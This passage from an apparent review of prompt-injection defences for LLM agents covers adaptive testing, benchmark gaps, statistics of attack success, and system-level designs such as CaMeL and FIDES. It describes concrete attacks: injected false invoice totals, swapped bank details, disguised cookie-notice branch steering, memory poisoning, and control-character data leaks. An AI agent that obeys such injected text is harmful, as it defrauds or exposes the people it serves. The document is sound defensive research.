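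A broken defence can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a limited part of a broader defence because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. They say their attacks still worked against several filters combined, but give no success rates for the combinations.

All the models in these studies are now old. GPT-5, one of the newest in Nasr and colleagues' competition, was already hard to attack in some challenges. In one travel scenario, the success rate per submission rounded to 0.0% with and without ProtectAI's classifier. But results from a resistant model can be misleading. The fixed message never worked on GPT-5 Mini, while the search usually did.

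Chang and colleagues' results for the newer GPT-5.6-Luna hint at the same pattern, since some AgentDojo attacks worked on it only after rewriting. However, the attacks were rewritten to fit a set of categories, so the results do not show how well the model would resist a search that learned from its responses.

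## How to test a consistency check and report the result

Suppose a developer runs 500 known injections through a new consistency check, and it stops 495 of them. The check would probably stop similar texts too, but this test does not measure whether it would stop someone who reads its documentation and keeps rewriting an injection to get it through.

A fixed test can still rule out a defence. If existing attacks succeed, testers don't need to search for new ones. But other attacks may work even when those fail. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can never prove a defence robust, so testers should try as hard as they can to break it. Readers can conclude little from a low attack success rate unless the report describes that effort.

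*PISmith* (2026), which trains a language model to write injections, reports both static and adaptive results. The table shows some of its averages over 13 benchmarks, with Qwen3-4B as the assistant. The static attack is the standard combination of familiar tricks. The paper classes DataFilter as a preventive defence, like sandwiching.

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR, 1 attempt | Adaptive ASR, 10 attempts |
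|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Sandwiching | 74% | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% | 71% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |

PIGuard and DataFilter have the same static score, but PIGuard gives much less protection under adaptive attack.

### State the claim and the attacker's access

A testable claim of robustness specifies the system, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can change and see, and the number of attempts, so "robust to prompt injection" is too vague to test. For the invoice assistant, a testable claim might be: "An attacker who can edit one comment field, knows how the check works and sees only the final summary can make the assistant report a false total in fewer than 5% of cases within 50 attempts."

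The tester should also decide before the test what each result would mean. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for defences that check an agent's actions. If these defences keep attack success near zero against a strong attacker who knows the policy, the result supports the field's confidence in them. If they fail as earlier defences did, the published figures were not measuring security.

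*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes its attacker's access unusually clearly. The attacker knows the user's task and, after each attempt, learns whether the attack worked and sees the assistant's tool calls and visible replies. It never sees the system prompt, the model's weights or any hidden reasoning, and it isn't told which defences are in place. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that a real attacker would rarely know so much about the task and would risk exposure with each failure, so they don't present their success rates as estimates of real-world risk.

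Someone testing a particular check should give the attacker details of it, including its design, prompts, declared theme and threshold. These details can change the attack's success rate, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON. A developer who thinks real attackers will lack this information can report success rates with and without it.

### Pair on-topic attacks with harmless instructions

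Off-topic injections should be easy for a consistency check to catch, so a test made up of them would overstate how well the check works. The test also needs harmless inputs that contain instructions, because without them a check that rejects every instruction will appear to make no mistakes.

The tester can avoid both problems by pairing each on-topic attack with a legitimate instruction in the same document and style. These pairs are made up:

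| User's request | Harmless instruction in the invoice | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the invoice | Subtract last month's credit, which the supplier did grant | Subtract a credit that does not exist |
| Pay the invoice | Quote the invoice number with the payment | Send the payment to a different account |
| Do whatever the invoice asks | Log the payment at its true amount | Log the payment as $50 |

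If a check flags both instructions in a pair, it is probably reacting to the presence of an instruction. If it flags neither, it may be checking only the subject. In some pairs, the two instructions may be impossible to tell apart from the text alone. The test should keep these pairs because the assistant will meet such cases in use.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Yuetian Chen (not the Chen of TopicAttack), Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages for assistants that browse the web. The two pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain an injection. If the pages with and without injections had been collected separately, a detector could score well by learning differences in topic or layout.

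The clean pages keep ordinary instructions such as button labels and help text, and even strong models often mistook these pages for attacks. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score among the general models prompted to act as detectors, but it flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of clean pages, depending on the page format. The invoice pairs would be even harder, because the harmless version has an instruction where the other version has the injection.

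### What existing benchmarks leave out

A tester who relies on published benchmarks may never try some kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues applied their nine dimensions to nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo. Each dimension has two categories, so any two dimensions can combine in four ways, such as an injection that is both on-topic and conditional. The 36 pairs of dimensions give 144 combinations.

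Nineteen of the 144 combinations (13%) did not appear in any benchmark. Most of the missing combinations involved rarer properties, such as hidden text, conditions and attacks split across several documents. Of the 36 combinations that join two of the less common categories, 15 were missing.

These figures probably understate the problem. A combination counts as covered if any of the nine benchmarks contains it, but many researchers use only one or two. Counting pairs also doesn't show whether the benchmarks cover three properties occurring together, and the nine dimensions allow 512 complete descriptions of an attack. One benchmark, AgentPI, was chosen partly for its on-topic attacks on content, but its full dataset is not public, so Chang and colleagues had to label it from the paper that describes it.

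A large benchmark can still be narrow. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different attack texts from a public competition, but only four scenarios. Chang and colleagues labelled the scenarios instead of the texts, so their count doesn't reflect any variety in how the competitors wrote their attacks.

Damianakis and Psounis measure that kind of variety by counting how many of the 34 techniques for constructing an injection in the PIATLAS list produce at least one success. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a test that omits the defence's weakest point will overstate the defence's strength. In results they cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to imitate the structure of a conversation. The general search had evidently not made full use of that technique.

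A test can have a high success rate and still miss many vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis describe a study called ASPIRE, in which a search that kept refining attacks that already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that kept trying new attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81.

Covering every attack technique is not enough to test a consistency check. PIATLAS deliberately leaves out the attacker's goal, so a tester could try all 34 of its techniques without writing an on-topic injection. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, recommends varying the user's task, the injected task, the type of attack and the length of the document. It found that defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

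### The 40-case experiment

Chang and colleagues tried to fill a gap with the rewritten AgentDojo cases mentioned earlier. They paired each of the 40 user tasks in the office workspace with one randomly chosen injected task. GPT-5.6-Terra then rewrote every injection to be on-topic, conditional and content-only. An automatic labeller accepted 35 of the rewritten cases at the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

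The original and rewritten cases were run on GPT-5.6-Luna, with and without defences, and later on an older model, Llama 3.3 70B. PromptArmor uses a language model to remove injected instructions before the assistant reads them. CaMeL separates planning actions from reading untrusted text. The DeBERTa classifier is a small trained detector.

| Defence | Luna, original ASR | Luna, rewritten ASR | Llama, rewritten ASR | Llama, rewritten utility |
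|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17.5% | 25% | 35% |
| MELON | 0% | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 7.5% | 5% | 35% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% |

On Luna, the original cases could not distinguish any of the defences from no defence. The rewritten cases could, and the defences also differed in utility. PromptArmor and the DeBERTa classifier had the same attack success rate, but the assistant completed 90% of users' tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with the classifier. With CaMeL it completed 27.5%.

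MELON's result fits its design, because MELON compares tool calls, and these attacks had a condition attached and didn't change which tools the model chose. But the difference between 20% and 17.5% is one case (eight versus seven out of 40), so the experiment doesn't show that MELON made Luna more vulnerable.

The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the three properties. The rewriting could change the user's task, the attacker's objective and the test for success as well, so Chang and colleagues call the shifts descriptive, not causal. A cleaner experiment would change one property at a time and hold the attacker's goal fixed. This is easy when adding a condition but harder with content-only attacks, because changing a sentence in a summary is a different goal from sending somebody's files to a stranger.

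Nobody revised the rewritten attacks after a defence stopped them, so CaMeL's 2.5% does not estimate how CaMeL would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

### Attack the whole system and check the successes

The tester should count an attack as successful only if the same text passes the check and gets the assistant to comply. The search for that text should be allowed to use feedback from both the check and the assistant.

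A detector's score cannot replace this test, even when the detector and the assistant are the same model. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once to use in a task. The models followed 11,035 injections during the tasks, although they had correctly flagged 74% of the pages containing those injections when classifying.

People, as well as programs, should attack the system. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human attackers the details of every defence in place. They advise academic researchers to spend time attacking their own defence by hand, because they are often well placed to find its weaknesses. Designers also have a reason to stop early, so it helps if outsiders can easily run the defence and attack it themselves.

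The next step is to check which attacks worked. Automatic judges can be badly wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of scoring the same attacks. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that examined the answers. Of 50 selected answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

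Long searches make a judge's mistakes more serious. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, a search of 64 failed attempts has a 47% chance of being recorded as a success.

An assistant can misread an invoice without any help from an attacker, so the tester should rerun each successful on-topic attack with the injection removed. If the assistant still reports $50, the injection was not the cause. Repeating the attack with the injection in place shows whether it works regularly or worked once by luck. *The Great Pretender* (2026), which studies chance in jailbreak tests, notes that a stricter standard over ten runs can sharply lower an attack's reported success rate.

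An unreliable attack can still do harm. If it gets one payment through to a fraudster, the victim loses that money even if a second attempt would have failed. The report should give both the share of cases in which the attack worked at least once and how often it worked when repeated.

### How much 40 cases can show

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, 7 of 40 attacks succeeded on undefended Luna and 1 of 40 succeeded with CaMeL. A confidence interval shows how far such figures could be from the long-run rate. The Wilson interval, which *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) uses for attack success rates, works well with small counts. For an observed share *p̂* in *N* cases, its limits are

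(*p̂* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Successes in 40 cases | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (no defence) | 17.5% | 8.7% to 32.0% |
| 1 (CaMeL) | 2.5% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| 0 (every original case) | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |

The overlap between the first two intervals does not settle whether CaMeL helped. Both systems were tested on the same 40 cases, so it is better to compare them case by case. If CaMeL stopped six of the seven successful attacks and let no new ones through, a result at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time if CaMeL made no difference. If it stopped all seven but let a different one through, the figure would be about 7%. The totals are consistent with both possibilities, so the evidence that CaMeL helped is only suggestive.

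If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all 40 attacks fail is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 7.2%, so a system that lets through one attack in 14 could still block all 40. The Wilson limit is slightly higher because it comes from a two-sided interval. To bring this 7.2% bound below 1%, a tester would need 299 attacks with no successes.

Larger tests still leave some uncertainty. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a study of attacks on models that read images, used 100 cases per model. Its interval for an 85% success rate runs from 76.7% to 90.7%, and the study warns against reading much into a one-percentage-point lead.

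All these intervals assume that the cases are a random sample from a larger set of similar cases. They account for chance in which cases were drawn, but not for an attacker who picks the most vulnerable case or writes a better injection.

### What happens after repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt may offer little protection if the attacker can try again. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

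1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of 392 attempts, which raise the chance to 98%. Two researchers could therefore report success rates of 1% and 98% for the same attack.

The formula uses the chance of success for one particular case, so applying it to an average over many cases can mislead. If an attack succeeds in 10% of cases on the first attempt, every case may have a 10% chance on each attempt, and the attack will then have succeeded in about 65% of cases after ten attempts. But if the attack always succeeds in one case in ten and never in the others, the success rate after ten attempts will still be 10%. Seven successes in 40 cases, with one trial each, are compatible with either pattern.

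Attempts are rarely independent. Ten nearly identical injections tend to fail together, while an attacker who learns from each failure should improve. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the attempt limits before the test and reporting the success rate at each limit, how varied the attempts were, and whether the search stopped at its first success.

### BrowseSafe-Adapt

Chen and colleagues' BrowseSafe-Adapt shows how far real searches depart from the formula. It turns their collection of web pages into an adaptive benchmark that revises failed attacks:

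1. It starts with a page, a user task, an attacker's goal and an existing injection. The researchers define success before the search begins.
2. It runs the assistant in a simulated environment and checks the answer, any changes the assistant made, or both.
3. If the attack fails, one language model examines what went wrong and another rewrites the injection. They can change its wording, format and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.
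4. It resets the environment and tries again, up to 64 times.

The program stores earlier attempts, grouped by strategy and by the part of the goal they failed to achieve. It favours groups that have made progress but gives a bonus to those it has tried less often, so that the search does not keep refining one idea.

The researchers ran it on 1,024 tasks for each of seven assistants. The fourth column below applies the independence formula to the first-attempt rate. The last two columns show the adaptive results separately for attacks that only had to change the assistant's answer and attacks that had to make the assistant change something in an application.

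| Assistant | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | Formula for 64 | Answer goals | Action goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 73% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 27% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 32% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 85% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 93% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
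| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 85% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 32% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The formula gives far too high a success rate for Sonnet 5, perhaps because the attacks on many of its tasks failed however they were revised. It gives far too low a rate for Kimi K2, where revision evidently made the attacks much better. The close match for Flash-Lite is a coincidence, since the attacks had succeeded on 78.9% of its tasks after eight attempts, where the formula gives 28%.

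First-attempt rates were also a poor way to rank the assistants. Sonnet 5 looked four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5, but it was much more resistant after the attacker adapted.

On every assistant, attacks on the answer succeeded more often than attacks that required an action. This matters for invoices because a false total only has to change the answer. However, the benchmark does not report results separately for on-topic attacks, and its starting injections are mostly blunt. The researchers classed about 96% of those in the full collection as explicit, which may partly reflect how they found them. Most came from pages that a detector or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged, and language models then had to agree that each page contained an injection. Both stages could easily have missed a fraudulent invoice written in ordinary business language.

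Chen and colleagues also tested their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on Flash-Lite. It reads each page first and withholds any page that it flags.

| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | ASR, first attempt | ASR, 8 attempts | ASR, 64 attempts | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 4.0% | 78.9% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections and flagged 6.9% of clean pages. It mostly delayed adaptive attackers rather than stopping them, raising the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, with each failed search counted as 64. The delay could still be useful if the operator notices repeated failures, but the study did not test whether anyone would.

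### How to spot a weak evaluation

The result for the undefended assistant should come first. If the attacks rarely work without a defence, as with Chang and colleagues' original cases on Luna, testing with them cannot show that the defence does anything.

A report that calls an attack "adaptive" should describe what the attacker learned from the defence and changed in response. For a consistency check, readers should also look at a few of the injected tasks, because testing the check on invoices with injected requests for advertisements gives little evidence of how it handles invoices with injected requests for a false total.

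A report should give the number of cases and attempts alongside the success rate. The search should continue until the success rate stops rising. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, attacks had succeeded on 69.6% of tasks after 16 attempts and 84.2% after 64, so stopping at 16 would have made the detector look better. Testing with too few attempts can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that one jailbreak method led another by 32 percentage points in their original test, but trailed it by 50 after they changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

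A high detection rate is suspect if the report omits false positives or utility, because a check can achieve it by rejecting almost everything. A report is also unreliable if it counts an attack as failed because the user's task was completed. Flash-Lite still completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 attacks that got it to take a harmful action despite BrowseSafe-Guard.

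## Defences that restrict what an accepted input can do

The tests of BrowseSafe-Guard showed that a persistent attacker can often get past a detector. A developer can instead assume that some malicious text will reach the assistant, and limit what that text can make the assistant do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls these defences "system-level" because they enforce rules outside the language model instead of filtering its input or retraining it.

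### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to use two language models, one that can act but never sees untrusted text, and one that reads untrusted text but cannot act. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, CaMeL works as follows:

1. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fixes which tools run, in what order and under what conditions.
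2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from a document, the interpreter passes the document to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and only returns a value, such as an amount or a date.
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies, and it refuses calls that break them.

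An injection can make the quarantined model return a false value, but it cannot add a tool call because the planning model never reads the document.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty and colleagues) summarises CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. It stopped every attack of the kind it is designed to stop.

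### The invoice under a fixed plan

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice. CaMeL's plan might be to read the invoice, have the quarantined model summarise it and show the result. An injected instruction to pay the invoice has no effect, because the plan contains no payment. But an injected instruction to report the total as $50 can still work, because the quarantined model can put the false total in its summary while the interpreter runs the plan as written.

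Chang and colleagues use these two injections to separate attacks that change an assistant's actions from attacks that change only the content of those actions. Content includes the details passed to a tool, so an expected payment can still go to the wrong account. The table adds a policy requiring payment details to come from a trusted source, such as the company's supplier records.

| User's request | What the attacker adds to the invoice | Fixed plan alone | Fixed plan and payment policy |
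|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the invoice | An order to pay it | Blocked | Blocked |
| Summarise the invoice | An order to report $50 | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| Pay the invoice | A fraudster's bank details | Can succeed | Blocked |
| Do whatever the invoice asks | A request to log the payment as $50 | The planner cannot write a full plan | The planner cannot write a full plan |

The payment policy has a cost. It also blocks payment to a genuine new supplier whose bank details appear only on the invoice.

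### Information-flow control

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data and uses the labels to decide what a program may do with it. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES around this idea. Each piece of data has an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a list of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, it also combines their labels:

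integrity(*xy*) = trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Software then checks two main policies before a tool call. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only on the basis of trusted data, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. Even if an injection has taken control of the agent, the second policy still prevents it from sending confidential files to unauthorised people.

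The first policy would block much of an ordinary agent's normal work, because once the agent has read an email from outside the company, everything it then decides counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted data in variables, which its planning model can pass to a tool without reading them.

Some decisions depend on what a variable contains, such as when a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if a recent email requests a meeting. FIDES can limit a quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no", and a policy can let the agent act on that answer because one word leaves little room for an injection. But a false "yes" may be enough for a fraudster if the question is whether a manager has approved an invoice. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

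Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies enabled. AgentDojo's own checks had recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. Across the study, they rejected some recorded successes because the attack had changed only text, without altering the agent's course of action or leaking anything confidential. The $50 summary would be such a case, so the zero count is not evidence that FIDES would stop it. The researchers also treat replies to the user as inconsequential, though they acknowledge that a malicious email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

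The next table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same policies. That comparison is right for a company that has already decided to enforce the policies, but the fall in average utility from about 84% to 50% is more relevant to one still deciding. A better model reduces the loss. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 68% of tasks with OpenAI's o1 and 41% with GPT-4o.

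### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that only summarises invoices doesn't need a payment tool, and without one it can't pay anybody, whatever it reads. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an incident in which an agent could reach both a company's main database and the data needed to restore it. The possible damage depended on the agent's permissions, which a warning in its prompt would not have changed.

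Progent limits what an agent can do in each task. A set of rules lists the tools the agent may use and the arguments it may pass to them, and ordinary code checks every call against those rules. Progent's developers report that it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, a result that Narisetty and colleagues cite.

However, a language model writes Progent's rules and can loosen them after reading a tool's results. Narisetty and colleagues targeted this model with an adaptive attack, using an injection that described the malicious action as harmless, authorised and necessary, much like the false prerequisites that can mislead a task-alignment judge. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule writer, and averaged the results of three runs.

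| Setting | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent, standard attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. They tried only one handwritten template, so a proper search for better templates might do much better. The workspace results don't show whether Progent works, because the agent ignored those injections even without it.

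### Asking the user to confirm

When a policy would block something the user may want, the system can ask the user to approve it. CaMeL does this, so a user could approve the new supplier's account. But people who see many such requests stop reading them, and an attacker can try to deceive the user as well as the model.

A confirmation request needs to show the user any reason to hesitate, such as an account that differs from last month's. Asking only "Allow this payment?" doesn't do that. Looking at the invoice may not help either because, as Chang and colleagues point out, a user can't judge an instruction that the model receives but the screen doesn't display.

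The review's verdict also has to determine whether the agent can act. Jarmak warns that some review systems record a rejection but still let the agent carry out the action.

### Tool arguments and the choice of branch

A plan can contain conditions, and untrusted data can influence which branch the assistant takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studied this in assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen. It adapted CaMeL so that the planner writes a program covering everything it thinks might appear on the screen. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

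Many of the plans included a step for dismissing cookie notices. The researchers made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the quarantined model returned the advertisement's position as the place to click. The assistant followed its plan and landed on the attacker's website. The researchers call this "branch steering" because the attacker chooses among steps that the planner has already written.

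Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks. One compared the screen with the page's underlying code, but it failed when the advertisement's code also resembled a cookie notice. The other asked a second model to verify where the assistant was about to click. Tiny changes to an advertisement's pixels got past this check, even after the researchers made it strict enough to raise many false alarms.

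They had left out data policies, which are hard to write for these assistants. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but a click at a given point on the screen could do almost anything. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system completed 31 of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The claim that it keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance relies on the second figure, which assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt.

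### Final answers

CaMeL's stated scope excludes attacks that only produce misleading text. This is a serious omission when someone will use a summary to approve a payment.

Text can also have effects outside the conversation. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on a command-line application. When a user asks about one customer in a spreadsheet, an injected instruction makes the model collect data from other rows and include it in a sequence of control characters. The Terminal program on a Mac interprets the sequence and sends the data out in a request for an internet address. A policy that checks only tool calls would miss this because the model doesn't call a tool to send the data. The operator would also have to restrict what the answer may contain.

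### Poisoned trusted sources

Labels help only if they are correct. Narisetty and colleagues note that the released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

An attacker can also get malicious text into a source that the system trusts. In a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a document about Albert Einstein contained an instruction to ask the user whether the summary had been helpful. When the user replied, Copilot stored in its memory a malicious rule that affected later conversations. Chang and colleagues point out that an assistant can later treat such a rule as trusted guidance, even though it came from an untrusted document. Developers therefore need to control what an assistant writes to memory as well as what it reads.

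The payment policy has the same problem. If a fraudster first gets someone to change the supplier's bank details in the company's records, the policy will approve payments to the fraudulent account.

### Requests that delegate decisions to the document

*AutoDojo* sorts user requests into three groups by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests state the action and all its details. Others state the action but take details from a document, as in "pay this bill". The most open requests, such as "do everything on my to-do list", also leave the choice of action to the document. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases with the most open requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups.

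Filters left in place much of the difference in attack success between open and fully specified requests. When *AutoDojo* adapted its attacks to the filter PIGuard, they succeeded in 54.2% of cases with the most open requests and 17.3% with fully specified ones. Three system-level defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the success rate at or below 11% for every group of requests.

Part of this protection comes from preventing the agent from acting on instructions in the content it reads. For many open requests, Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read data, so an injected payment fails, and a genuine payment on the to-do list would presumably fail too. FIDES provides more direct evidence of this problem, since many of its failures in the bank setting were tasks in which the user wanted the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Task-alignment judges have the same difficulty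 with such requests.

### Leaks through refusals and errors

Labels usually track data that one step passes directly to another, but information can also leak through the system's choice of action. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks against their own system, one of which used an error that the attacker could trigger.

A refusal can also reveal private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an assistant that uses two models and CaMeL-style tags to work with a user's private notes. The policy stops every forbidden message, but anyone who can see the refused requests in full can learn about the notes. Showing only which tool the system refused reveals nothing, so operators should be careful about who can read detailed error logs.

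### Adaptive tests of these architectures

Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly tested system-level defences against fixed attacks, as they once did with filters. *AutoDojo* partly fills this gap by running adaptive attacks on four system-level defences and six others. It rated CaMeL the most effective overall, although CaMeL caused the largest loss of utility on four of the five models.

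DRIFT was less resistant to adaptive attacks. It relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adapting the attack raised its success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those rates are still low, but when a defence depends on a model's judgement, an attacker can write inputs that mislead the model.

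The search had only six rounds for each attack target, and the attacker didn't know which defence was in place. *AutoDojo* therefore shows that CaMeL resists a short, uninformed search, which is a weaker test than Nasr and colleagues applied to the twelve defences in their study.

*AgentSys* (2026) tests its own defence against adaptive attacks. In this system, isolated agents read untrusted data and can return only structured values that match a set format. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the defence cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0.78%. An attack written by hand to exploit the format check raised the rate to 1.43%, and a program that kept refining its injections reached 2.06%.

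These results suggest that system-level defences are harder to break than filters, at least for attacks that need a forbidden action. The results are much less informative about attacks that use only permitted actions. Foerster and colleagues' cookie notice worked without breaking the plan, and one content-only attack in Chang and colleagues' 40 rewritten cases succeeded despite CaMeL.

### What laboratories and a cyber agency say about filtering

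OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published a similar view in an article by David C, which implies that developers should not expect a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection.

In Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, an adaptive attacker also succeeded more often with repeated attempts, rising from 4.7% of the time with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have reached about 99% after a hundred, so some cases evidently resisted repeated attack. Narisetty and colleagues therefore overstate the result slightly when they describe it as a failure rate that climbs towards certainty. Still, few operators would accept a 63% attack success rate for an agent that can make payments.

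Research at large companies has moved in the same direction. Google's research group hosts CaMeL's code, and Microsoft's researchers developed FIDES. Costa and colleagues write that banks, hospitals and large businesses need firmer guarantees than filters or model training can give. These are researchers' projects and arguments, and don't commit either company to a position on filtering.

### Consistency checks as one layer

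A consistency check can still be useful as a fast filter that stops copied injections with little overhead. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, call layered defence mandatory because no single safeguard is reliable against the worst inputs.

A check may also catch attacks that an architecture does not block. Chang and colleagues say that information-flow control still needs a classifier when an insider writes the injection or someone has mislabelled a source. A detector could catch a clumsy instruction to report $50, which CaMeL would let through.

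The case against layering is strongest when the layers are alike. Two detectors that look for commands, for example, will both tend to miss a false total presented as an accountant's correction. An adaptive attacker can also search for a text that passes both detectors, as Nasr and colleagues report doing with combined filters. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks may therefore together miss more than the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

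False alarms also add up across detectors. If two detectors each wrongly flag 7% of harmless invoices, together they could withhold up to 14%. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, PIGuard and ProtectAI's classifier each reduced utility by a quarter to a half on every model.

An extra layer of defence can also make people careless. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) describes the protection that surface-level defences give to multi-step assistants as an "illusion of security". A company might install a filter, see it block hundreds of crude attacks, and then let the assistant pay invoices without confirmation, which would leave the company less safe than before. The filter is still worth having if it rarely blocks genuine invoices, but the company should set the assistant's permissions as if the filter were not there.
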